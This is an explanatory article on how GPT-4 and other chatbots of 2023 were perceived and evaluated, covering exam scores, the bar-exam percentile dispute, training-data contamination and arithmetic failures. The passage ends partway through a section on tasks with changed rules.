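# Perceived and actual capabilities of large language models in 2023, and why informed observers disagreed about them

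## What were the language models of early 2023, and what does it mean to say what one can do?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies train these programs on very large collections of writing. Few people outside research and software used them directly until 30 November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone with an account could use for free. Within four months most Americans had heard of it, according to The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. In March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, and competitors launched their own chatbots.

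People who knew the field well disagreed about what the language models of early 2023 were. OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulation of the bar exam, the American licensing test for lawyers, and that its result would place it in roughly the top tenth of candidates. In the same announcement, it pointed to a set of ten logic-puzzle prompts on which GPT-4 fails, and in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) it acknowledged that the model sometimes makes simple reasoning errors that seem inconsistent with its competence in other areas. This combination would be very strange in a human candidate. A team at Microsoft nonetheless saw GPT-4 as an early form of general intelligence, while the psychologist Arthur Glenberg and the cognitive scientist Cameron Jones argued in The Conversation that such chatbots do not know what they are saying because they have no bodies.

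Some of that disagreement is philosophical and some concerns evidence. But a good part arose because people were often using different programs under the same name, and often meant different things by "can".

### What people could use, and when

OpenAI (2022) presented ChatGPT as a "research preview" running on a model from its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. ChatGPT had no internet access, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted at the time. OpenAI later introduced a paid plan, ChatGPT Plus, and extended it beyond the United States on 10 February 2023.

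Three days before that, Microsoft had opened a limited preview of a new version of its search engine, Bing, whose chat window searched the web and cited sources. Microsoft (2023) said only that the new Bing ran on a "next-generation" OpenAI model more powerful than ChatGPT. OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March. GeekWire reported that Microsoft confirmed the same afternoon that the Bing preview had been running an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks, so a fair number of people had formed an opinion of the model before they knew they had used it.

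GPT-4 was harder to reach under its own name. ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month, could use it up to a cap. Programmers who wanted to connect their software to it had to join a waitlist. The model could also accept images, but at launch OpenAI offered that feature to only one partner. Everyone else could use GPT-4 for free through Bing. *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone* (Morris, 2023) reported that the wait for Bing had shrunk to almost nothing by 16 March.

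Two competitors arrived in the same fortnight. *Introducing Claude* (Anthropic, 2023), also dated 14 March, announced Claude and a lighter, faster model, Claude Instant. Businesses such as Notion had tried them in a closed test; others could request access or use Claude through Poe, Quora's chat app. Google opened Bard on 21 March, only in the United States and Britain and again with a waitlist. The programmer Willison got through the waitlist within a few hours (*Google Bard is now live*, 2023). Bard could run searches, but *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) described the model behind it as a "lightweight" version of LaMDA, Google's dialogue model.

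The remark "ChatGPT can't do this", made in the spring of 2023, could refer to the free GPT-3.5 or the paid GPT-4, and a short conversation would not always show which. OpenAI described the difference as subtle in casual conversation and said it appeared once a task was complex enough. Asking the program did not help either. In *GPT-4 is here! OpenAI's newest language model*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a new subscriber selected GPT-4, asked what it was, and was told that it was GPT-3 and that GPT-4 did not exist. Most of its training data ended in September 2021, before GPT-4 existed. The model also changed over time. OpenAI planned to update the version that programmers got by default, and promised to keep the original March version available only until 14 June.

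OpenAI also withheld most of what an outsider would want to know about GPT-4. The technical report describes it as a Transformer, the standard neural network design for language, trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted with human feedback. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, hardware, computing budget or training method, or how it assembled the data. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, said competition was the main reason at the time and safety would become more important with more capable models, Fortune (2023) reported. The lack of information about the data affected disputes over ability most directly, because when GPT-4 answered a well-known puzzle correctly, nobody outside the company could check whether the puzzle and its solution had been in the training text.

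### How the models produced text

*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) defines a large language model, in the strict sense, as a function. Its input is a sequence of tokens, and its output is a probability for each token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives "apple" as one token and splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able". To write a reply, the software around the model draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the function again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces a token that marks the end.

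The software chooses each token partly at random. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99 after "The capital of France is", almost every reply will be the same. On a harder question, the right continuation may have a probability of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.3, and the answer will vary from one try to the next. Developers could make the software always take the most likely token, but Hsiao and Collins explain that this would not produce very creative responses, so Google allowed "some flexibility" and showed Bard's users several drafts. OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT lists the resulting instability among the model's limitations. ChatGPT might reply that it did not know the answer to a question, then answer correctly when the user reworded the question slightly or just tried again.

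The models' probabilities came from two stages of training. In the first, pre-training, the developer adjusted the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that it got better at predicting the next token in an enormous body of documents. For GPT-4, these included correct and incorrect solutions to mathematical problems, sound and weak reasoning, and statements that contradicted one another. The resulting base model continued documents but did not reliably answer questions, since a question in a document could just as easily be followed by another question.

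The second stage turned the base model into a chatbot. For ChatGPT, OpenAI first had people write example conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and trained the model to imitate these conversations. It then sampled several replies to the same message and had people rank them. It used the rankings to train a separate reward model to score replies as the rankers would, then used reinforcement learning (adjustment by trial and reward) to push the chatbot towards high-scoring replies. It repeated this process several times.

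OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions before and after the second stage. So the models' knowledge came mainly from pre-training, while the helpful, orderly manner that influenced how people perceived them came from people's preferences among replies. Those preferences were an imperfect guide to truth. OpenAI acknowledged in the ChatGPT launch post that the reinforcement learning had no "source of truth" to check answers against, and that the rankers favoured longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

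The model could take into account only what fit into its context window, the maximum length of text it could process at once. The standard version of GPT-4 had a window of 8,192 tokens, and a version with limited access had one of 32,768, or about 50 pages. A model's weights also stay fixed while people use it, as *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out, so GPT-4 did not learn from a user's corrections in one conversation for use in the next.

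ChatGPT at its launch also lacked tools. It had no calculator or search engine and could not run the programs it wrote, so it had to do even long multiplication by predicting tokens. The chatbots of early 2023 also did no hidden reasoning before answering. A current model may generate a long stretch of reasoning that the user does not see before it replies, but GPT-4 began its reply at once and could work through intermediate steps only in the reply itself. Chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking the model to write out those steps before its answer, helped because each step became input for the predictions that followed. Much of this has changed. By May 2026, OpenAI's leading models accepted about a million tokens, according to the guide site ScriptByAI, and the company's release notes for September 2026 describe a ChatGPT that searches and lets users choose how much reasoning it does.

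### What it means to say that a model can do something

If someone gives a model the same scheduling puzzle ten times, each time in a fresh conversation, and it answers correctly seven times, observers may disagree about whether it can solve the puzzle. One may say yes, because seven correct solutions could hardly be an accident. Another may say no, because nobody would say that a calculator can add if it got the sum wrong three times in ten. They agree about the replies but disagree about whether "can" means succeeding sometimes or succeeding reliably.

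A model's capability is what it can do when asked in some reasonable way, which may differ from what it does on a given try. Its reliability is how often it gets a kind of task right across repeated tries and varied wordings. In the invented case, both observers are partly right, because the model has the capability but its reliability on this puzzle is about 70%. Perceived capability is what a person believes a model can do, rightly or wrongly.

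People who try a task only a few times can easily reach opposite conclusions about whether a model can do it. If the model succeeds with a probability of 0.7 on each independent try, two people who each ask once will get opposite results in 42% of cases (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If one person asks three times, the chance of at least one right answer is 97.3%, and the chance of three right answers is 34.3%. In the 63% of cases where some replies are right and others wrong, someone who wants to know whether the model ever succeeds and someone who wants to know whether it always does will report opposite findings from the same three replies. Bowman (2023) warned in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that brief interactions with these systems are often misleading, but most of the public had no other evidence.

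More formal definitions of capability tend to require some reliability. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that, roughly, a model has a capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The "tried" condition matters because a chatbot's refusal of a request doesn't show that it lacks the ability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires a model's average score over many similar questions and many prompts to stay significantly above a baseline and be robust to small changes of wording. It also separates latent capabilities, which suitable prompting can bring out, from absent ones, which the model would need further training to acquire.

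*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the model's probability of success, using two thresholds. Below the lower one, which is close to zero, success is practically impossible. Above the higher one, the model counts as reliably able to do the task. Between them are tasks that it solves on some tries and not on others. The model counts as reliably able to solve the scheduling puzzle if the upper threshold is 0.6, but not if it is 0.9. The choice of threshold depends on how the model will be used, not on how it behaves. A success rate of 0.7 is enough for someone looking for ideas to check but too low for someone calculating drug doses.

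A success rate of seven in ten can also hide different patterns. The failures may be due to chance in how the model's answers were sampled. Or, if the ten tries used ten wordings, seven wordings may always work and the other three never, which would make the model dependable for a practised user but not for a newcomer. A single failure is therefore weak evidence of inability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists other possible causes, including ambiguous wording and an error in how the tester's software reads the answer, and treats capability as a regularity that shows up only over many similar items.

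Successes can be just as misleading. In the summer of 2023 a widely shared result suggested that GPT-4 had become far worse at recognising prime numbers between its March and June versions. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noticed that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. They ran the models on 500 composite numbers, chosen without small factors so that they would not be easy to spot as composite. This time the June version scored higher, because it almost always guessed "composite" while the March version almost always guessed "prime". In most cases neither version carried out the check, even when its reply listed the divisors to be tried. The March version had scored well on the original test because of its habit of answering "prime", and the June version scored badly because that habit had changed. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish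 capability, which a model gets from pre-training, from behaviour, which later fine-tuning can alter considerably, bringing out some capabilities and suppressing others.

### Putting a number on a belief about a model

Perceived capability can be measured if people state it as a probability. The security researcher Carlini (2023), in *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, built a game on this idea after noticing how confidently people spoke about what language models can and cannot do. The player sees a question and enters the probability that GPT-4 answers it correctly.

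One can judge such forecasts by their calibration, meaning how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated person who says "80%" a hundred times is right about eighty times. But a forecast can be well calibrated and still tell us little. If GPT-4 solves half the questions in a set, a player who enters 50% for every question is perfectly calibrated but does not indicate which half it solves. Chirag Shah, an information scientist, made a similar complaint about chatbots in The Conversation, writing that even when they are wrong only 10% of the time, "you don't know which 10%".

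Log loss takes account of both. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.105 if it comes true (−ln 0.9) and 2.303 if it does not (−ln 0.1). A forecast of 50% scores 0.693 either way, so that is the score of a player who always answers 50%.

The penalty for misplaced confidence is steep. If the model has a 0.7 probability of getting each task right in a long run of tasks like the scheduling puzzle, a player who says 90% every time receives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303, or about 0.76. That is worse than the penalty for saying 50% every time, while saying 70% would have reduced it to about 0.61. A player who always says 90% needs to be right at least 73% of the time to do better than someone who always says 50%.

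OpenAI applied the same measure to GPT-4. It took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and compared the probability the model gave each of the four answer letters with how often that letter was correct. The base model was highly calibrated. The second stage of training, which produced the version people talked to, made calibration significantly worse.

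## What could the models do well, and what did their exam scores show?

OpenAI reported GPT-4's bar exam result in a table of 34 exams, contests and sets of programming problems. It took the questions from past papers and commercial practice material. For multiple-choice questions, it showed the model several solved examples, then had it write an explanation and choose an answer. It refined this procedure on a spare exam when one was available, and ran the scored exam only once. Contractors with marking experience graded the essays in exams that assessed writing quality. The results varied widely, as a selection shows.

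| Exam | GPT-4 (human percentile) | GPT-3.5 (human percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 of 400 (about 90th) | 213 of 400 (about 10th) |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 163 (88th) | 149 (40th) |
| GRE Verbal (graduate school admission) | 169 of 170 (99th) | 154 of 170 (63rd) |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 (54th) | 4 of 6 (54th) |
| USA Biology Olympiad semifinal | 87 of 150 (99th–100th) | 43 of 150 (31st–33rd) |
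| AP Calculus BC | 4 of 5 (43rd–59th) | 1 of 5 (0–7th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 30 of 150 (6th–12th) | 36 of 150 (10th–19th) |
| AMC 12 (the same, for older pupils) | 60 of 150 (45th–66th) | 30 of 150 (4th–8th) |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 392 (below 5th) | 260 (below 5th) |
| LeetCode, easy problems | 31 of 41 | 12 of 41 |
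| LeetCode, hard problems | 3 of 45 | 0 of 45 |

GPT-4 did best on exams that reward wide knowledge and short answers. It did much worse on literature essays and unfamiliar problems. On AP English Literature, an exam that American pupils take for university credit, it answered 40 of 55 multiple-choice questions correctly, but its three essays earned only 39% of the available marks. On LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews, it solved three quarters of the easy problems and almost none of the hard ones.

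GPT-4 scored 30 on the AMC 10, less than the 37.5 it would have earned by leaving every question blank. The contest has 25 questions with five options each, and gives six points for a right answer, none for a wrong one and 1.5 for a blank. All of GPT-4's points came from five right answers, the number random guessing would get on average. It did better on the harder AMC 12, with ten right. But 25 questions is a small sample, and the base model did worse on the AMC 12, with five right compared with seven on the AMC 10.

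GPT-4's Codeforces rating averages very different outcomes. OpenAI tested it on ten recent contests, allowed it ten attempts at each problem, and simulated each contest 100 times. In about half of the simulations, GPT-4 solved no problems, which gives a rating of zero. On its best contest, the rating settled at around 1300.

Some of the main scores also came from a version of GPT-4 that the public could not use, because those exams included questions with pictures. Without image input, GPT-4's score on the quantitative part of the GRE fell from 163 (80th percentile) to 157 (62nd percentile). The bar exam has no images, so that score did not change.

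### Benchmarks, everyday requests and medicine

Researchers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%. The best earlier system from outside OpenAI, which was specially tuned, had reached 75.2%. On HumanEval, which asks for short Python programs, GPT-4 scored 67.0% and GPT-3.5 scored 48.1%. These results are for the base model, but the chatbot did about equally well on exam questions. Leading models now score so high on both benchmarks that the results no longer distinguish them.

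GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 looked smaller in a test closer to ordinary use. OpenAI collected 5,214 prompts that people had sent to its models and showed raters a reply from each model, without saying which was which. The raters preferred GPT-4's reply 70.2% of the time.

The evidence on languages is good but indirect. OpenAI used Microsoft's translation software to put MMLU into other languages. In 24 of the 26 languages it considered, including Latvian, Welsh and Swahili, GPT-4 beat the best score that any earlier model had achieved in English. This shows that GPT-4 could understand exam questions in those languages, which a translator must also do, but the test did not involve producing a translation. The technical report also includes a demonstration of summarising, in which GPT-4 read images of pages from a research paper, summarised the paper and explained one of its diagrams step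 by step. One example chosen by the developer shows that GPT-4 could summarise a paper, but does not show how reliably it could do so.

Some of the models' strongest results were on medical questions. *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* tested both models on three German medical licensing exams. GPT-4 answered 796 of 937 questions correctly (85%) and GPT-3.5 answered 548 (58%), just below the usual pass mark of 60%. Students averaged 76%. *Evaluating the competency of ChatGPT in MRCP Part 1* reviewed results on British exams for qualified doctors. GPT-3.5 failed eight of nine, while GPT-4 passed nine of eleven. GPT-4 failed the orthopaedics exam, which requires at least six years of clinical experience, and the radiology exam, which requires at least two. It passed every exam that doctors can sit with a year's experience or less.

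### How good was the bar exam score?

Newspapers and law professors repeated the bar exam result more than any other, usually as "better than 90% of test takers". The Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers, takes twelve hours over two days. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and half from six essays and two practical tasks, in which candidates use supplied materials to write a document such as a legal memo. States set the pass mark between 260 and 273, most often at 270.

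Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the bar exam and reported the results in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*. It answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 68% for the average student on a preparation platform run by the exam's publisher. It did best in contracts (88.1%) and worst in civil procedure (61.1%). Katz and colleagues graded its essays and practical tasks at an average of 4.2 out of 6, where 4 is generally a pass. It made serious mistakes in dividing up the assets of an invalid trust and in applying the rule against perpetuities, an old property rule that many law students also struggle with. Its total score was 297, one point lower than OpenAI reported.

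Converting those points to a percentile was harder, because the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, publishes no percentiles for it. OpenAI's report gives a source for the percentiles of most other exams but none for this one. In a footnote to an early draft, Katz and colleagues mentioned that a chart from "a recent exam administration" would put GPT-4 near the 90th percentile. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to find out which candidates GPT-4 was being compared with.

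The figure matches a chart for the February 2019 Illinois bar exam, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people take the bar exam in July, soon after law school, and many February candidates failed the previous July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. February candidates also score much lower than July candidates. The median score was about 264 in February 2019, compared with 282 in July 2018. On the July chart, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

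July candidates also include people who have failed before, roughly 23% of them nationally. To compare GPT-4 with first-time candidates only, Martínez had to estimate the distribution of their scores. He assumed that it was normal, the familiar bell curve. Official figures give first-timers a mean of 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, and the examiners scale the essay half to match, so the mean total is 287.6. For the spread he used the pass mark and first-time pass rate in New York:

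σ = (x − μ) / z

Here σ is the standard deviation, x the pass mark, μ the mean, and z the point on a standard bell curve where the share below it equals the exam's failure rate. His percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is then (298 − 287.6) / 35, or 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, at the 62nd percentile.

Finally, he compared GPT-4 with people who had passed and could therefore become lawyers. About 31% of first-timers in his model score below 270. That leaves 69%, and since 62% of all first-timers score below GPT-4, the passing candidates it beats make up 31% of the total. Dividing 31 by 69 gives the 45th percentile. (His abstract has the 48th, but his results give the 45th.)

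| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates (estimate) | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed (estimate) | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The largest drop, from the 90th percentile to the 68th, is also the best supported, because it relies only on the two official charts. The estimates for first-timers depend on the bell curve and on a spread taken from a single state. The 15th percentile for essays is probably somewhat too low, because Martínez left out everyone who scored below 135 on the essay half, as though they had all failed. Some of them would have passed because of a strong multiple-choice score, and GPT-4 scored higher than they did on the essays, with 140. He admits that the assumption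 is implausible but expects the errors in the two halves to balance.

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters, for *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), that they stood by the 90th percentile but planned to correct "points of confusion and misunderstanding" in the final version of their paper. They considered the figure conservative because they had thrown out high essay scores for GPT-4 and had used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have set law students back. Neither reason addresses the main objection, that February candidates are an unusually weak group. The July chart that Martínez used is from 2018, so it also predates the pandemic.

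Other institutions also reported the percentile loosely. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, a press release from Katz's university, Illinois Tech, put a score of 75% at the 90th percentile. Bucerius Law School, where Katz also works, put the same score in the top 15%. The 75% is GPT-4's accuracy on the multiple-choice half of the exam. The July chart puts that score at the 86th percentile, so "top 15%" is about right for that half alone.

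The points themselves are also in some doubt, mainly those for the essays. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test 50 times and got almost exactly the same accuracy, 75.6%. Official essay graders train for the job, use a detailed marking guide for each question, and practise on a common set of scripts until they agree. A law professor and an attorney from the research team marked GPT-4's essays together, knowing that a model had written them. They compared the essays with sample "good" answers whose own marks are unknown. The team had also split the essay questions into parts and given the model one part at a time, because it gave fuller answers that way. As a check, they sent samples to other lawyers, who gave marks at least as high.

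Martínez calculates that if the essay half should have scored nine points lower, GPT-4's essays would fall to the 31st percentile of July candidates. GPT-4 would have to lose more than 28 points to fail the exam in most states. So it very probably did pass, which was the main claim of Katz and colleagues, but it didn't outscore 90% of the people who normally take the exam.

GPT-4's multiple-choice score also depended on the prompt. It got 70.9% of the questions right when simply told to answer them, and 79.5% of the same questions right when the prompt had clear formatting, a mention of the bar exam and several solved examples. Among people who had passed the exam, those scores would rank at the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

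### Had the models already seen the questions?

Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test questions, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. A model that has read a question with its answer may reproduce the answer without being able to solve a new question of the same type.

OpenAI checked whether the exam questions had appeared in the training data. It removed all spaces and symbols from both, picked three random strings of 50 characters from each question, and searched for them in the training data. If it found any of the three, it counted the question as contaminated. It then recalculated each exam score without the contaminated questions and reported the lower of the two scores. OpenAI counted none of the bar exam questions as contaminated, 39% of the LSAT questions, and 73% of the AP US History questions. Removing them made little difference to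 the scores on most exams, so OpenAI concluded that contamination was not a serious problem.

On the LSAT, GPT-4 got 64% of the contaminated questions right and 84% of the others, although memorised answers should have raised its score on the contaminated ones. The likely reason is that the contamination check covered only the question and any accompanying text, not the answer, so a match could mean only that a reading passage had appeared online.

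The check could also miss questions the model had seen. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, called it brittle because it would overlook a question that someone had reposted with different names and numbers. It could also miss partial copies. If half of a question's 50-character strings were in the training data, the check's three random picks would all miss them about one time in eight.

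Programming contests allow a better test, because their problems have dates. GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021, so it is unlikely to have memorised later problems. The programmer Horace He gave it twenty of the easiest problems on Codeforces. GPT-4 solved all ten that dated from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. If its ten successes had been distributed at random among the twenty problems, the chance of all ten being old ones would have been 1 in 184,756. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried easy problems from different weeks of 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved those from before 5 September and none from after 12 September. When they gave it only a problem's title, it produced a link to the problem's contest, with the round number off by one. It had no internet access, so it must have remembered the link.

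Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, did this on a larger scale, with 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. To estimate how often GPT-4 might have seen each problem, they counted how often it appeared on GitHub, where programmers share code. After allowing for difficulty, they found that each unit of increase in the logarithm of the GitHub count raised the odds of GPT-4's program passing a test by 4.5% for old problems. They found no relationship for new problems. They also tested GPT-4 on Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles usually solved by writing a program. There the corresponding increase in the odds was 47.8% for old problems, and GPT-4 solved none of the new ones.

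The Project Euler result is the clearest evidence of memory, because Roberts and colleagues asked GPT-4 for only the final number, with no program to calculate it. Few of these puzzles can be solved that way, so a correct answer to an old one was probably remembered. On Codeforces, where GPT-4 had to write a program, the GitHub count had a small effect. It would raise an even chance of passing a test to about 51%. Difficulty mattered far more, both before and after the cutoff, so GPT-4's programs still passed some tests on new problems and did better on the easier ones. In one of the checks for memory, GPT-4 was also no better at recalling the titles of problems that were common on GitHub. Contamination clearly helped GPT-4 with old problems, but these results don't suggest that it relied on memory alone.

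How much this matters depends on the exam. OpenAI calculated GPT-4's Codeforces rating from recent contests, so memorization contributed little to the rating of 392, which is one of the worst results in the table. GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM-8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, but OpenAI had deliberately included part of the benchmark's practice set in the training data and advised readers to take this into account.

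The risk is low but not zero for the bar exam. Katz and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from earlier exams, which the examiners sell, although Narayanan and Kapoor had inferred that the exam was new. The essays and practical tasks were publicly available, but they date from July 2022, ten months after the cutoff. The medical results are also fairly safe. As Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, researchers from Microsoft and OpenAI tested GPT-4 on American medical licensing questions that were behind a paywall. In the German study, GPT-4 did best on the April 2022 exam, which was also after the cutoff, answering 287 of 315 questions correctly.

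### What an exam score says about a model

Even a completely new exam may not measure in a model what it measures in a person. Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a test measures the ability people take it to measure. A law graduate's score on 200 multiple-choice questions matters because people who can answer them usually have other abilities that a lawyer needs.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this inference does not hold for language models. A model has read so much that almost any exam question resembles something in its training data, even if the exact question is new, so it can succeed with much shallower reasoning than a person would need. Professional exams make the problem worse because they overemphasize subject knowledge, where the models are strongest, and underemphasize practical skills. The bar exam is also closed-book, and Martínez observes that a model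 with a huge training corpus in effect takes it open-book. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that comparing people and models this way produces misinformation, and that researchers should instead study professionals who use the models in their work.

This is a convincing objection to the claim that GPT-4 was as good as a lawyer, and OpenAI's own table supports it. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the bar exam result rose by 80 percentile points. The LSAT result, which is meant to measure the reasoning that law students need, rose by about half as much, and the GRE Writing result did not rise at all. If all three tests measured one general ability in the models, as they might in people, the results should have risen by more similar amounts. GPT-4's high bar exam percentile therefore doesn't show that it had the skills the exam leaves out.

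Exam scores are still useful for comparing two models, since anything artificial about the questions applies to both. ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, got 49.2% of the multiple-choice bar questions right, and GPT-4 got 75.7%. GPT-4 did better in all seven areas of law, including contracts (88.1%, up from 48.5%) and torts (64.9%, up from 43.2%). The gain on the German medical exams was similar, from 58% to 85%. Better memory could explain part of this, but the July 2022 essay questions were new to both models, and the average mark on those rose from 3.0 to 4.2. The markers knew which model had written each essay, so the multiple-choice gain is stronger evidence. These comparisons show that GPT-4 could answer many kinds of question that GPT-3.5 could not, but they don't measure how useful either model was to a lawyer or a doctor.

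The practical tasks in the bar exam are also a partial exception to the complaint that exams test only knowledge. They are set in a fictional jurisdiction, and candidates must use the cases and statutes supplied, even where these contradict real law. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to find these tasks harder than the essays, because it would have to set aside what it had learned, but it scored 4.2 out of 6 on both. In one task it correctly concluded that a court could annul a marriage but had no power over the couple's property in another state, a distinction that ChatGPT missed. Such tasks are closer to legal work than multiple-choice questions are, although a real client's problem does not come with all the relevant documents.

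For some purposes, exam performance itself is what matters. A university that needs to know whether students could cheat with GPT-4 can learn a lot from its exam results, whether or not the model reasons as a student does.

### The perfect score on MIT coursework

In June 2023, Zhang, Florin and colleagues made a much stronger claim in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*. They reported that GPT-4, with prompt engineering, achieved "a perfect solve rate" on 288 questions from the coursework for degrees in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They picked the questions at random from 4,550 they had collected from 30 courses, including problem sets and final exams, leaving out those with images or without a known solution.

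The method makes that result almost meaningless, because it kept every answer that got full marks and retried only the failures. Zhang and colleagues first had GPT-4 answer each question directly, then used GPT-4 again to mark the answer from 0 to 5 against the official solution. If the mark was below 5, they tried again, showing the model the three most similar questions with their answers. Questions still below 5 went through chain-of-thought prompting, then a round in which the model criticised and revised its own answer. In the last stage, the model answered in the role of several experts whom it had named itself.

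If someone with the solutions tells a model "wrong, try again" until its answer is right, the model gets help that a student taking an exam does not. With enough attempts, any model that has some chance of success on each question will approach a perfect score this way. A model with an independent 50% chance on each try will solve a question at least once in five tries 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). On a multiple-choice question, it can just try each option. Someone who used GPT-4 for a problem without a known solution would have no way to tell which of its five answers to keep.

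Using GPT-4 as the marker added another source of error, because each retry gave it another chance to accept a wrong answer. If it gave full marks to one wrong answer in ten, a question that GPT-4 could not solve would still pass within five tries 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). The examples may also have given away answers. They were the three items most similar to the question, and many of the 4,550 items are parts of longer questions, so the examples could easily include a neighbouring part whose solution contained much of what the model needed.

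The same paper's result for GPT-3.5 is more informative, because that model had only one try at each question and saw no examples. It solved about a third of the questions overall, with 93% in the introductory Python course and 6% in signal processing. GPT-4 marked these answers too, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they look much more like the rest of the evidence from 2023.

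## Where did the models fail, and what explains the pattern?

Answering an exam question takes several skills at once, so it is rarely clear what caused a wrong answer. In 2023 several research groups gave the models simpler tasks and varied one thing at a time, such as the length of a number, the order in which a fact was stated or the name of an action. GPT-4 often did well on one version of a task and badly on another that would look much the same to a person. These differences reveal more about how it produced its answers than any total score does.

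### Multiplication with more digits

People who can multiply three-digit numbers on paper can also multiply five-digit numbers, because the method is the same. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on multiplying numbers of up to five digits. When both numbers had three digits, GPT-4 gave the right answer 59% of the time and ChatGPT 55%. The models got all products of one- and two-digit numbers right but hardly any with four or five digits, according to Ananya's Science News article *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*.

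Accumulating errors may explain part of the decline. Long multiplication of two three-digit numbers involves nine single-digit products, and two five-digit numbers involve 25. If a model gets each product right with an independent probability of 0.95, it gets all nine right 63% of the time (0.95⁹) and all 25 right 28% of the time (0.95²⁵). The models' real decline was steeper, perhaps because longer problems also require more carrying and adding. Dziri and colleagues prove more generally that if every step has a fixed chance of error, and a wrong intermediate result rarely leads to the right answer by luck, the chance of a correct final answer falls exponentially to near zero as the number of steps grows. The proof does not cover a model that detects and corrects its mistakes.

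The other part of their explanation is that the models matched pieces of a problem to pieces they had seen before. To test this, the researchers trained the older model GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, up to four digits by two. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones. Training it on fully written-out solutions did not help with larger problems. The written steps were also a poor guide to how the model reached its answers. On four-digit by two-digit problems, which the written-out training set did not include, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed at least one mistake in the working.

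The models' wrong answers also showed signs of shortcuts. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so 351 × 373 must end in 3, and the first digits of the numbers roughly indicate how the product begins. The models learned both patterns, so they could produce plausible, partly correct answers without doing the whole calculation.

In late 2026, multiplication is no longer a practical weakness of the leading models. They can work through a long calculation before replying, or run a program that does it exactly.

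### Familiar tasks with changed rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed a rule in each of eleven kinds of task while keeping the general procedure the same. In the simplest, GPT-4 had to add two-digit numbers in a base other than 10. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so 10 comes straight after 8. To add 27 and 62 in base 9, one first adds 7 and 2, which makes nine, written as 0 with 1 carried. Then 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, giving another 0 and another carried 1. The answer is 100, while in base 10 it would be 89.

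| Base | GPT-4, no request for steps | GPT-4, told to think step by step | The same, with 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

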